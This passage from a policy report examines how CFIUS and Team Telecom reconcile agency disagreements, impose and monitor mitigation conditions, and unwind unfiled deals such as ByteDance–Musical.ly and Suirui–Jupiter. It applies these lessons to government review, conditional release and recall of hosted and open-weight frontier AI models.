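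At the end of August CFIUS told the companies that the deal posed a national security risk. Officials worried that Nippon Steel's decisions might reduce American steel production. In September CFIUS let the companies withdraw their notice and refile it, which moved the deadline for a decision past the November election.

When the investigation ended on 23 December, after the extra 90 days, CFIUS told Biden that its members had still not reached a consensus and referred the deal to him. He prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025, the eleventh of the 15 days he had to decide, and the companies sued.

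Biden's order gave the companies 30 days to abandon the deal, but CFIUS extended the deadline to June. On 7 April President Trump ordered a new review. He gave CFIUS 45 days to advise him on whether the companies' proposed security measures were sufficient, and asked for each member agency's position and reasons. On 13 June he allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, which gives the government some rights in U.S. Steel. The sale closed on 18 June, eighteen months after the companies announced it.

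CFIUS did not publish how its members divided, so the official record doesn't show whether one agency or several held out in December. But the case is good evidence that a deadline can force a decision without producing agreement, because the committee met its deadline by passing the disagreement to a President who had announced his view nine months earlier.

The result was also unstable. Biden blocked the deal in January and Trump allowed it in June, though the steel industry had changed little in between. Companies could reasonably conclude that when the committee is divided, the outcome depends on who is president. If the committee had unanimously supported the deal, Biden might still have blocked it, but he would have had to overrule all his security agencies.

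### Team Telecom's vote

Foreign-owned companies often need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry international calls or land an undersea cable in the United States. For more than two decades, the FCC has asked other agencies for advice on licence applications from these companies. Team Telecom began as an informal group of the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments. President Trump gave it a formal structure in April 2020 through *Executive Order 13913*.

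Those three departments are its permanent voting members, and the Attorney General chairs it. Senior officials first try to reach a consensus. If they fail, the department heads decide by majority vote, and the chair breaks any tie. Three members can tie only if one abstains, though the President can add members.

The Treasury, State and Commerce departments, the US Trade Representative and several other offices only advise Team Telecom's three members. The advisors have 21 days to object when the members want to recommend refusing a licence, revoking one or imposing unusual conditions. If the two groups can't agree after further talks, the three members vote again without the advisors. The chair must notify the President of a contested recommendation and wait at least 15 days before sending it to the FCC, which gives the President a chance to intervene.

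Team Telecom only makes recommendations. The FCC gives weight to them but makes its own decision on each licence (FCC 2020).

| | CFIUS | Team Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent voting members | Nine | Three |
| First stage | 45 days | 120 days |
| Second stage | 45 days | 90 days |
| Intelligence assessment | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Start of the clock | CFIUS accepts a complete notice | The chair judges the applicant's answers complete |
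| If members disagree | The President decides | The members vote |
| Who can approve | CFIUS or the President | The FCC |

Team Telecom's members have much more time than CFIUS officials to use the intelligence assessment. If it arrives on day 30, Team Telecom has 90 days left in its first stage, while CFIUS has 15. Team Telecom's vote ensures that the committee reaches a recommendation, but the procedure around the vote can add two months. If members used both stages and then spent the full time on an advisor's objection, the notice to the President and the formalities of sending the recommendation, an application could take almost nine months after the clock started.

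### Team Telecom's times before and after 2020

Before the 2020 order, Team Telecom had no deadlines. In one notorious case, the state-owned company China Mobile applied for a licence in 2011, and the FCC refused it in 2019 on the agencies' recommendation. Skadden's *Executive Order Seeks to Modernize* (2020) describes reviews that could "languish for months or years".

Lawyers noticed a weakness in the new deadlines within days. The 120 days start only when the chair decides that the applicant has fully answered the committee's questions, and the order doesn't limit how long officials can keep asking them. HWG (2020), a law firm, warned that the deadlines "could prove meaningless in practice". Officials can also extend either stage if the applicant fails to answer a later question.

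The warning was partly right. *How Team Telecom Can Conduct Faster Reviews in No-Risk Cases* (Plotinsky, 2023), written by a former Justice Department official who helped draft the order, estimates that a 120-day review often takes six to eight months. That would mean two to four months are not counted toward the official limit. Even so, this is far better than eight years, and the committee very rarely uses its second stage.

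Plotinsky, who modelled much of the Team Telecom order on CFIUS, thinks companies exaggerate how much faster CFIUS is than Team Telecom, given how many CFIUS cases are refiled. The two processes differ partly in when they take extra time. Team Telecom takes it before the review clock starts, while CFIUS restarts the clock when a case is refiled.

The FCC has since shortened the wait before the review starts by requiring applicants to answer a standard set of questions when they apply. For undersea cables, that wait has averaged 22 days from referral since the change, according to the FCC's draft order *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026). A full 120-day review would bring the total to less than five months.

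That average covers only six applications, all of which the FCC had already granted. It leaves out any application whose applicant was still answering questions, so the true average could be longer. Still, standard questions seem to have worked better than the 2020 deadline alone, probably because applicants can prepare their answers before the government asks.

Industry reports give much longer times. *Modernizing Subsea Cable Oversight*, from the telecommunications trade association TIA, reports that licensing a cable used to take about nine months and now takes well over three years in some cases. Analysys Mason's *Submarine cables are fundamental to maintaining US tech leadership* (2026) puts the time from planning a cable to switching it on at more than five years, up from about three.

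An industry group commissioned the Analysys Mason report, which relies on interviews with cable companies, their suppliers and their lawyers. Its figures also include delays that have nothing to do with Team Telecom. One law firm told the consultants that the FCC's initial processing had grown from about three weeks to as much as six months. The figures are poor evidence about the 2020 order, but they suggest that a deadline for one agency may not help much if applicants also have to wait for another.

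### Skipping the committee

On 25 June 2026 the FCC adopted rules that presumptively exempt an undersea cable application from referral to Team Telecom if the applicant certifies that it meets ten security standards (FCC, 2026). The standards in the draft rules included enhanced cybersecurity, limits on ties to foreign adversaries and a promise to report certain security incidents within 72 hours. The FCC took some of them from recent mitigation agreements, so applicants accept in advance roughly what Team Telecom would have asked for.

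The exemption mainly helps established companies. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*, an applicant must hold a fairly recent cable licence with a mitigation agreement, although from 2028 a recent licence granted through the exemption will also count. A company landing its first cable would still have to go through the committee.

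The FCC also kept the right to refer an exempt application. During the consultation, a coalition of cable companies objected that this would defeat the purpose of the exemption. The FCC responded in the draft that it would do so only in "narrow and compelling circumstances". This seems a reasonable compromise because officials can't list every future threat, but it means applicants can't be completely sure of avoiding a review.

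### Whether agencies should have to agree

The main argument for consensus is that each agency has a different part of the evidence. If Defense and Homeland Security could outvote Energy on Norrvik's purchase, they might overrule the only officials who understood the pressure sensor. When all three must agree, the majority has a reason to listen to Energy, and Energy has a reason to explain its position.

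Agreement also makes a decision more durable. Once every agency has accepted a CFIUS clearance, the safe harbor prevents any of them from reopening the case without specific grounds. Team Telecom has no such safe harbor, so its members can vote to review an existing licence again even if they had no objection the first time.

The argument against consensus is that it gives the slowest agency a veto, or at least the power to delay. Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy*, describe how this has worsened. Heifetz is a practising CFIUS lawyer, and Grotto is a Stanford researcher who served on the National Security Council. They write that Treasury, Commerce, State and the Trade Representative often used to argue for approving deals and handling them efficiently, but that this view now has less influence in the committee. Officials now have an incentive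 to ask about even remote risks, because someone may later blame them for a deal they allowed.

Team Telecom's rules go further in the same direction by letting all four offices that used to speak up for investment advise but not vote. Majority voting removes the single-agency veto, but it may not make approval any easier if every voter is a security agency.

Heifetz and Grotto propose an Efficiency Advocate inside Treasury who would look for duplicate and unnecessary questions and press for more decisions by day 45. The advocate would also publish yearly figures on how many questions officials asked, when they first circulated draft conditions, and how far into a case they told companies about a concern. These figures may be the most useful part of the proposal, because they could show whether agencies waste time or difficult deals need it. But the advocate would have little power over other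 departments and would have to follow Treasury's position in each case.

A second proposal would discourage unnecessary conditions on deals. Heifetz and Grotto report a consensus among CFIUS lawyers that officials increasingly demand mitigation conditions to protect themselves from political criticism. The two propose that the deputy secretary of each lead agency certify in writing that the conditions are necessary and proportionate to the risk. The conditions would expire after five years unless deputy secretaries renewed them. Certification would make weak demands more embarrassing to defend, but it could slow cases while staff waited for a busy deputy secretary to sign. An agency that found conditions too hard to justify might oppose the deal instead.

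They also suggest approving deals from known investors automatically after 30 days, unless CFIUS finds that a case needs more vetting or mitigation. In one version, only a senior official could stop the automatic approval, on the ground that the American business was too sensitive. An agency can currently hold up a deal by doing nothing, but under this rule a senior official would have to act to hold it up.

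Their other six proposals have less to do with agreement between agencies:

- publish anonymised decisions on which deals CFIUS covers
- stop ordinary encryption from triggering mandatory filings, and simplify the technology test
- exempt harmless company reorganisations from mandatory filing
- relax the conditions for exempt investors from close allies
- let investors buy a passive stake before clearance and receive extra rights, such as a board seat, afterwards
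- set professional standards for the outside monitors and auditors who check mitigation agreements.

Heifetz and Grotto argue that none of the nine proposals would materially harm national security. Their evidence comes mostly from lawyers who represent companies, though they add that many officials accept the criticism of mitigation. These lawyers are well placed to notice pointless questions, but they can't see the classified information that may have prompted some of them. The proposals to measure delay and move responsibility to senior officials are therefore easier to support than the proposal for automatic approval, which could let a risky deal through by accident.

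### Four agencies and one AI model

Reviewing a frontier model would also take several agencies. The NSA can test whether the model helps attackers break into networks, and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, knows how well American infrastructure could withstand such attacks. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, has the most experience working with developers. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, can judge whether an answer about weapons design is dangerously accurate.

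In June 2026, the government had no public rule for combining agencies' views on an AI release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of the government to approve GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had no published list of those agencies and no way to know what would happen if they disagreed. The process had the main disadvantage of consensus, that any agency might hold up the release, but lacked the deadline and safe harbor that CFIUS provides.

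The Fable 5 recall shows why agencies should share evidence. By Anthropic's account, CAISI rated the model's safeguards highly, yet the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had ordered the recall. If the law had required a written assessment from CAISI before the export controls took effect, Commerce officials might still have acted, but they would have had to explain why they disagreed with it.

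An AI review could get its threat assessment earlier than CFIUS does. The intelligence agencies could write a general assessment of which hostile groups want to misuse AI models and what they still lack to do so, then update it every few months. Officials would have it on the first day of each review and could spend the 45 days on the model itself. They would need a new assessment only if a particular release changed the threat, such as through a planned preview for foreign partners.

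Standard questions like Team Telecom's would also help. If developers knew in advance what all four agencies would ask about training, safeguards and earlier test results, they could submit one set of answers with the filing. A single lead agency should send any later questions, so that the NSA and CAISI don't both ask for the same thing.

Neither committee's rule for settling disagreements is quite right. A simple majority could let three agencies overrule Energy on nuclear weapons, the subject it knows best, while pure consensus could let one cautious official delay a model indefinitely. A sensible compromise would let any agency extend the review once, if its deputy head signed a written objection based on test results in its own field. After that, the agencies could hold back the model only by majority vote. If the agency with the relevant expertise lost the vote, it could appeal to the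 President, who would have 15 days to decide.

This compromise would suit hosted models. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so a serious objection from one expert agency should be enough to delay publication until the President decides.

The law should also limit what each agency can ask for. CFIUS can impose conditions only for risks that arise from the deal, but Team Telecom can also address risks that existed before the foreign investment. Plotinsky says this is a large part of why few applications get through Team Telecom without conditions. If officials reviewing an AI model had a similarly open mandate, they might use the release to demand changes to the developer's office security or hiring, and four agencies, each with its own list of such demands, would take much longer to agree.

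Finally, Congress would have to decide which agencies get a vote. A committee made up only of intelligence and cybersecurity officials would probably see the danger of a release more clearly than its benefits, such as helping companies find flaws in their software. Commerce could speak for those benefits, but it also enforces export controls and ordered the recall of Fable 5, so giving it a vote would not guarantee that anyone argued for release.

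## Clearance with conditions

If the Energy Department's only concern about Norrvik's purchase were the designs for Harlow's pressure sensor, CFIUS could clear the purchase with a mitigation agreement that kept the designs from Norrvik's staff. CFIUS can also impose conditions without negotiating them.

### What CFIUS may demand

CFIUS can set conditions only if other laws don't give the government adequate authority to deal with the risk, and only if the conditions would resolve it. The U.S. Code also requires officials to consider whether the conditions are likely to work, whether anyone can verify that the companies are complying, and whether the government can monitor and enforce the terms. If Norrvik's engineers had already read the sensor designs, for example, no one could verify a promise to disregard what they had learned.

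In July 2026 CFIUS published a Risk Matrix, which describes eight common kinds of risk and gives sample conditions. Tuesley, Skerry and colleagues expect it to help buyers and sellers discuss likely terms earlier (*CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance*, 2026). But the matrix isn't binding, and CFIUS can propose different terms or recommend prohibiting the deal.

An agreement for Norrvik and Harlow might include these terms, all of which resemble conditions that CFIUS used in 2025:

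- Harlow keeps the sensor designs on a separate network that Norrvik's staff cannot reach.
- Harlow appoints a security officer whom the government has approved.
- Harlow tells officials before it moves its data, and waits until they confirm that they don't object.
- Harlow keeps supplying the shipyard for five years.
- An independent auditor checks all of this every year.

Harlow would employ the security officer, but CFIUS would expect the officer to act in the national security interest of the United States and to be available to meet officials without anyone else from the company. In stricter cases, a proxy holder or voting trustee represents the foreign investor in running the business, and the investor becomes completely passive.

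The government can also take consent rights. When President Trump allowed Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government received a "golden share" that makes certain company decisions subject to its consent. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) calls this a significant development that may become relevant to other high-profile deals.

### How often CFIUS uses conditions

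CFIUS cleared 15 of the 207 notices filed in 2025 with a mitigation agreement. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives the number for each of the three previous years:

| Year | Notices | Cleared with mitigation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 286 | 41 | 14% |
| 2023 | 233 | 35 | 15% |
| 2024 | 209 | 16 | 8% |
| 2025 | 207 | 15 | 7% |

White & Case report higher shares, including 23% for 2022 and 9% for 2024, perhaps because they count refiled deals only once. Both sets of figures fall sharply in 2024. White & Case attribute this partly to fewer filings, but notices fell by only about a tenth that year, while clearances with mitigation fell by more than half.

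CFIUS also set conditions in ten other cases in 2025. In seven, the companies abandoned the deal, but officials wanted protection until the companies had separated or against a risk that remained afterwards. In the other three, CFIUS set interim conditions during a review or investigation.

### The objection to open-ended agreements

The White House's *America First Investment Policy* (February 2025), which called for a fast track for allied investors, also promised to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries. More generally, the memorandum said companies should complete concrete actions within a set time instead of taking on "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations".

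Under this policy, officials might ask Norrvik to sell Harlow's sensor business to an American company within six months. After the sale, officials would have little left to monitor. But Norrvik might prefer the open-ended agreement if the sensor was the main reason it wanted Harlow.

The policy has some justification. MLex (2026) quotes Colin Costello, a Freshfields lawyer who used to represent the intelligence agencies at CFIUS, on "zombie" agreements that remain in force after the risk has gone or another law has dealt with it. The statute already requires officials to review agreements periodically and end those that no longer serve a purpose. CFIUS ended 23 agreements in 2025 and 25 in 2024, so the policy had not yet produced a clear change.

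The policy came after the 2024 fall in mitigation, so it can't explain that either. The administration has also not followed its preference consistently, since its golden share in U.S. Steel is perpetual.

### Monitoring and penalties

Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each agreement. They must have a compliance plan that sets out how and how often they will check on the companies, and what they will do if the companies don't cooperate. The companies may also hire an outside monitor, but CFIUS must make sure the monitor owes the companies no fiduciary duty.

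At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year. During these visits, they interviewed executives and staff, inspected records and checked who could get into buildings and computer systems. At that rate, the average agreement would get a visit about once every six years.

CFIUS agencies made 79 monitoring visits in 2024, according to Thompson Hine's *Treasury Releases Annual CFIUS Report* (2025). MLex found that 2024 was an exception, with an average of 39 visits a year in 2021–2023 and 2025. Staffing probably limits the number, since officials at several member agencies told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that staffing levels affected their monitoring.

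With so few visits, CFIUS relies heavily on companies to report their own violations. Costello says the government learns of most violations this way and often forgives a first offence.

The largest CFIUS penalty was a $60 million fine against T-Mobile, a mobile phone company, partly for reporting incidents late. T-Mobile signed a security agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint, because the combined company would have foreign owners. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data and did not promptly report some of the incidents, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate and limit the harm. CFIUS sent a penalty notice in 2023, and the case ended in 2024.

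T-Mobile was the first fined company that CFIUS named publicly. BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024) reports that, according to the company, technical problems had affected a few law enforcement requests for information. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security, but it did not describe the data, so outsiders can't judge how serious the harm was.

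CFIUS's other fines in 2024 included $18 million from companies that had failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary. It also fined a company $8.5 million after the majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, which left the security director position vacant. The four fines it lists for 2024 total about $88 million, compared with about $3 million for the five from earlier years.

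When the U.S. Treasury Department raised the maximum fine for missed filings, it also raised the maximum for breaches, but the old limits still apply to agreements signed before the change took effect. CFIUS can also negotiate a plan to fix the problem, seek a court order, or make a company file its future covered transactions for up to five years. Its strongest threat is probably to revoke the safe harbor and review the deal again, which could end in a forced sale.

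### Why conditions take up the last weeks

CFIUS can't settle its terms until it has analysed the deal's risks. The lead agency then has to draft the terms and get comments from experts across the committee, so Norrvik could still be negotiating on day 80.

The companies also need time. The National Law Review notes that an agreement may require them to hire staff, set up costly compliance procedures or restructure the deal, and that these changes could remove the economic reason for buying the business.

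In 2024 Treasury proposed giving companies three business days to respond to each draft of the conditions, because slow replies had sometimes kept CFIUS from finishing an investigation in 45 days. Companies and their lawyers objected that the first draft often reflects a poor understanding of the business and takes longer than that to correct. Treasury partly gave way, and the final rule lets the staff chairperson decide whether to set a deadline, which must be at least three business days. CFIUS can reject the notice if the companies miss it.

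One commenter suggested a deadline for CFIUS to propose its terms. Treasury refused, saying a deadline was not feasible with nine agencies to coordinate. This seems one-sided, since a late proposal from officials uses up investigation time just as a late reply from the companies does. Treasury's concern about stalling is reasonable for deals that have already closed, because the buyer already has the business and little reason to hurry, but most buyers who are waiting to close want an answer quickly.

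Companies can save some time by agreeing, before they file, on which conditions the buyer must accept and which would allow it to abandon the deal. Reed Smith's *CFIUS annual report for 2025* (2026) advises them to write these terms into the contract.

### Conditions for releasing a model

Conditions could be more useful in AI review than they are in CFIUS cases, because a developer can change a model's safeguards or its list of customers more easily than Norrvik can change its shareholders. The main options work very differently for hosted and open-weight models:

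| Condition | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | The developer admits more customers at each stage | The stages end when the weights are public |
| Restricted users | The developer can refuse or close accounts | Anyone can pass on a copy |
| Stronger safeguards | Officials can test them and ask for repairs | Users can remove them |
| Logging | The developer can record how people use the model | The developer sees nothing |
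| Later re-testing | Bad results can lead to new limits or withdrawal | Bad results can only serve as a warning |

Staged access is closest to what the government has already tried. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 was a first stage, but it had no fixed end. A proper agreement would state what ends each stage. For example, twenty companies could use the model for two weeks, and the developer could then release it to the public unless officials identified a specific test the model had failed.

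Restrictions on users must be ones the developer can carry out, unlike the June ban on foreign users that led Anthropic to cut everyone off. A list of approved companies is much easier to enforce, but officials would still need to ask how each company controls its staff's access, as they would with Harlow's sensor designs.

A safeguards agreement could require the developer to block a certain share of attacks in an agreed test and to fix any serious new jailbreak within a set number of days. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 took less than three weeks, so some fixes would fit into a 45-day investigation. But stronger safeguards can also block more harmless requests. Officials would be blamed for an attack but wouldn't receive programmers' complaints about blocked requests, so they would have a reason to ask for more blocking than the risk justified.

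Logging would help officials find out whether the other conditions were working, but it would reduce privacy, because a full record of what people ask a model would be very sensitive. An outside auditor could search the logs for agreed signs of misuse and give officials only the relevant cases. The CFIUS rule that a monitor must owe no fiduciary duty to the company would be worth applying to the auditor.

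The developer should also have to report serious incidents within a few days. Anthropic has already promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and a binding agreement could penalize a developer for breaking such a promise.

CFIUS monitoring would be far too slow for AI. Site visits are six years apart on average, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period. T-Mobile's fine came about three years after its last violation. But officials could test a hosted model over the internet at any time. If it failed, they could order the developer to suspend the dangerous function while they decided on a fine.

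The White House's objection to open-ended agreements applies to some of these conditions but not others. A limit on hacking ability could stop serving a purpose within a year if weaker models caught up, so it should expire after perhaps six months unless officials renew it based on new tests. But a safeguard against helping with biological weapons may need to last as long as people can use the model, and the developer could not replace it with a single action completed by a deadline.

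### When there is nothing left to monitor

Most conditions on an open-weight model would fail CFIUS's tests once the developer had published the weights. A licence could forbid using the model for cyberattacks, but officials couldn't verify that everyone with a copy obeyed it. They could fine the developer for breaking its promises, but a fine would not change the copies people already had.

An agency that applied CFIUS's standard would therefore have to approve the release, refuse it, or set conditions that the developer could meet before publication. It might ask the developer to retrain the model without certain dangerous material or to publish a weaker version. Officials could test the final weights to see whether the change had worked. The White House prefers conditions like these, which require concrete actions with an end date. However, users with enough skill and data might be able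 to train the missing ability back in.

The agency could also require a period of hosted access before the developer publishes the weights. Power companies and banks could use the model to find and repair flaws in their systems, and officials could learn from the logs how people try to misuse it. Attackers would still get the weights eventually, but they would have fewer flaws to exploit.

Sharing the weights with a few partners first would be riskier. The developer could require each partner to keep the weights on a secure network and accept audits, much as CFIUS might require of Harlow, but these controls would stop working if any partner leaked the weights.

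## Reviewing deals that were never filed

CFIUS can review a covered transaction that nobody has filed, even years after it closed. Most companies are free not to file, so the voluntary system depends heavily on this power. An AI agency would need a similar power over dangerous models released without review, but a review after release would often come too late to undo the damage.

### From a tip to a filing

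CFIUS calls these deals non-notified transactions. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, the committee learns of them from other agencies, public tips, classified reporting, the news, commercial databases, Congress and companies that report their own deals. It identified thousands of possible cases that year and investigated 90 to decide which deserved an official inquiry.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026) in the Jupiter Systems case describes how CFIUS can review a deal that was never filed. If CFIUS thinks the deal may be covered and may raise national security considerations, Treasury can contact the companies and ask for information. If CFIUS then determines that it has jurisdiction, it can ask them to file a notice. The companies can refuse, but a member agency can start a review without them, so a refusal mostly gains them time.

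Suppose Norrvik had bought Harlow Gauge without filing, and someone at the shipyard mentioned the new Swedish owner to the Defense Department. Treasury might ask who owns Norrvik and what Harlow sells to the Navy. If the answers were reassuring, officials could drop the matter, but Norrvik still wouldn't have a safe harbor.

The law firm Steptoe gives the 2024 figures alongside those for 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
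|---|---|---|
| Deals investigated | 98 | 90 |
| Official inquiries opened | 76 | 62 |
| Filings requested | 12 | 9 |

About 15% of inquiries led to a filing request in each year. In two more cases in 2025, companies filed after hearing from officials but before getting a formal request. Steptoe suggests that the funding lapses may have contributed to the decline in 2025.

It is hard to tell from these figures how many risky deals CFIUS misses. Most of the thousands of possible cases may be harmless or outside its jurisdiction, or CFIUS may have enough staff to pursue only the most worrying ones.

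### Why companies file voluntarily

CFIUS's power to review an unfiled deal never expires. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) cites former officials who told Congress that not filing can leave a deal "open to executive branch scrutiny permanently". When the law doesn't require a filing, the parties can generally get a safe harbor only by filing voluntarily.

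Norrvik therefore has to choose between a few months of review now and a risk that lasts as long as it owns Harlow. Filing makes the most sense if Norrvik plans to invest heavily in the factory or sell it one day, because a lender or later buyer would probably ask whether CFIUS had cleared the purchase. Abandoning a deal is also usually cheaper than taking apart a business after buying it.

The incentive to file is weaker for small deals, because the legal work costs money even when the price is low. It may also fail with buyers who expect CFIUS to object, since they could lose the deal immediately if they filed but might keep the business for years if they stayed quiet. Jim Secreto, a former CFIUS official quoted in The Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026), says companies roll "the dice all the time on whether CFIUS actually comes calling".

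CFIUS requested only nine filings in 2025, so parties that choose not to file may often avoid review, although CFIUS presumably looks hardest for the riskiest deals. The chance that a deal escapes review helps justify mandatory filings for some sensitive deals.

### ByteDance and Musical.ly

The Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a US-based video app, for nearly $1 billion in November 2017 and merged it with TikTok in August 2018. ByteDance did not seek clearance from CFIUS. *TikTok on the Clock*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the company probably saw no obvious link to national security. By late 2019 TikTok was the most downloaded app in the United States, and officials were worried about Americans' data and Chinese propaganda. CFIUS opened an investigation on 1 November 2019.

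On 14 August 2020, President Trump prohibited the purchase and gave ByteDance 90 days to sell its interests in TikTok's US operations, according to Crowell's *CFIUS Review Culminates in Order Directing ByteDance, Ltd. to Divest TikTok* (2020). The order also covered data from American users. ByteDance and TikTok sued in November. The Congressional Research Service's *Restricting TikTok (Part I)* (2023) reports that the court put the case on hold in February 2021, after the companies and the new administration asked for time to negotiate. They were still negotiating in August 2023.

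The papers filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) include a draft security agreement from August 2022. The government decided that TikTok's proposed safeguards were inadequate. According to Debevoise's *National Security Update* (2024), the reasons were insufficient oversight and continuing foreign involvement.

In 2024 Congress passed a separate law banning TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration tried to arrange a sale. A joint venture controlled by American investors took over on 22 January 2026, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026).

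The separation is only partial. The 2020 order required ByteDance to sell all its interests, but ByteDance kept nearly 20% of the joint venture and licenses TikTok's algorithm to it. The joint venture is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that TikTok's global business would keep running e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States.

### Suirui and Jupiter Systems

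Jupiter Systems, a Californian company with about 30 employees, makes processors that connect the large video walls in command centres. Every branch of the US military has bought its products. Suirui, a Beijing video-conferencing company, bought Jupiter for $7.5 million on 28 February 2020. A person familiar with the matter told The Wire China that Suirui thought the deal was too small to report and that complying with CFIUS could be expensive.

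CFIUS did not contact Jupiter until March 2024. Its first emails bounced because they were addressed to a chief executive who had already left. Officials asked for a notice that month, and the companies filed one in October. In December officials told Jupiter that someone could tamper with its products to steal data or disable military systems. They proposed conditions, including passive ownership by Suirui and independent cybersecurity audits, but the companies turned them down. CFIUS rejected the notice in January 2025 because the companies had answered its questions late. The companies then refused to file another.

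Treasury began a review on its own initiative on 7 April, and President Trump ordered Suirui to sell on 8 July. That part of the case took 92 days, within the statutory limit of 120. But no such limit applied to the four years before CFIUS found the deal, the year officials spent seeking a filing and an agreement, or the time it would take to enforce the order.

Suirui had 120 days to sell Jupiter. CFIUS extended the deadline twice, to 3 February 2026, while Jupiter held unsuccessful talks with at least three Emirati companies. According to court filings, Suirui rejected an offer of less than $10.5 million from an American company, NanoLumens, though NanoLumens says the discussions were only exploratory. A Jupiter manager testified that Suirui did not expect the Chinese government to approve an American buyer.

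The Justice Department sued on 9 February, the first time it had asked a court to enforce a presidential order under Section 721. On 26 May the court put Jupiter into receivership, so an outside manager runs the company while the case continues. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) notes that Suirui lost control of the business but remained its owner.

Three days after the ruling, Jupiter Systems (2026) assured customers that it was "operating as usual". In mid-June the receiver warned that Jupiter's cash would run out within about a month. According to The Wire China's *Jupiter's Descent* (2026), the company was close to bankruptcy by August, and only Suirui had offered it money. The order was meant to protect the military, but if Jupiter fails, the military will lose a supplier it has used for more than two decades.

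### How long unwinding took

| | ByteDance | Suirui |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase to first CFIUS action | 2 years | 4 years 1 month |
| First CFIUS action to presidential order | 9 months | 15 months |
| Time the order allowed for a sale | 90 days | 120 days |
| Order to loss of control | 5 years 5 months | 10 months |

Both cases are probably much slower than usual. Freshfields argues that companies selling voluntarily normally do so faster and out of public view, so the famous cases are the ones where cooperation failed. Loyaan Egal, a lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Jupiter's Descent, The Wire China* (2026), points out that the first case of any kind is rarely the quickest. The next lawsuit may move faster now that one court has been willing to appoint a receiver.

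But cooperation after an order doesn't undo what happens in the years before CFIUS notices a deal. After Suirui bought Jupiter, the number of Chinese parts in Jupiter's products rose from two to more than 20, partly because it had started selling monitors made in China. A Shenzhen subsidiary grew from no staff in 2020 to 33 by 2023 and applied for 11 Chinese patents.

Jupiter's former head of sales says Suirui also got access to Jupiter's code and customer data, but a current manager told the court that Suirui had not tried to obtain technical information. If Suirui did copy the code, a sale of Jupiter would not remove Suirui's copy.

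A sale would also not affect products that customers already had. The Army uses Jupiter software in 40 of its systems. The Air Force stopped buying from Jupiter after the President's order, but another part of the Defense Department was buying Jupiter's processors again by December 2025, two months before the lawsuit.

### Late review of a hosted model

An AI agency should usually find an unreviewed model much sooner than CFIUS found Jupiter, because developers announce their public releases. It could still miss models that a company uses only internally or supplies to a few customers. It would also have to sort through many modified versions of existing models, so it might need a screening process like the one CFIUS uses to narrow thousands of possible cases to nine filing requests.

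Officials could act quickly once they had found a dangerous hosted model, because a developer can switch off a model almost at once, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. By contrast, removing Suirui from control of Jupiter took 322 days after the President's order.

Switching off the model would not erase what users had already obtained from it. An attacker would still have any working code the model had written and a list of the software flaws it had found. But if the developer kept logs, investigators might be able to identify the attacker and warn the companies whose software was vulnerable.

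Abrupt withdrawals also make customers look for models that no government can switch off. Lawfare argues that the Fable 5 episode did lasting damage to trust among users around the world, which will be difficult to repair. It reports that the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a new model as free from the risk of export controls, and that Palantir, an American defence contractor, encouraged customers to use open-weight models. If many customers followed that advice, the power to withdraw hosted models would protect fewer people. Officials should therefore give notice and block only the dangerous function whenever the risk allows.

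### Copies already sold to customers

Some customers want their own copy of a model, for instance because their data is too sensitive to send to the developer. Suppose a bank buys one, and officials later discover that the model is unusually good at breaking into payment systems. The developer may be unable to switch that copy off, particularly if it runs on a network without internet access.

Officials could still achieve a fair amount, because the developer knows who its customers are. The developer could stop selling the model, send the bank a safer version and ask the bank to delete the old one. An auditor could check the bank's computers but could not prove that no employee had kept a copy elsewhere.

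The bank might also resist if its own security team depended on the model. The Defense Department's return to Jupiter suggests that even a security-conscious customer may keep buying a product it needs while the government tries to remove the seller's owner. Recalls would work better if the law required developers to keep a register of copies and include recall terms in every sale. Officials could then give customers a short period to find a replacement, unless the danger was immediate.

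### Open-weight models after publication

Officials would have much less power over published weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a mandatory review needs a ban on models that fail it, including open-weight ones. It also quotes reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world "in minutes", so a ban would stop law-abiding American users, but hostile users would download the model anyway. The article compares this objection to the claim that gun control disarms only people who obey the law.

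The comparison with guns has some merit, because a ban can reduce misuse without stopping every criminal. But guns have to be made and moved one at a time, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. Banning a model after its weights are published would probably deter casual misuse but have little effect on a foreign intelligence service.

The companies that make open-weight models easy to use are a better target. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company instead of running their own copies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls that fail to achieve their aims, recommends that policymakers pay more attention to firms that provide access to models. Khawam likewise argues that export controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right points. American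 hosts could be ordered to stop offering a dangerous model or to add safeguards to their own versions, though foreign hosts might ignore such an order.

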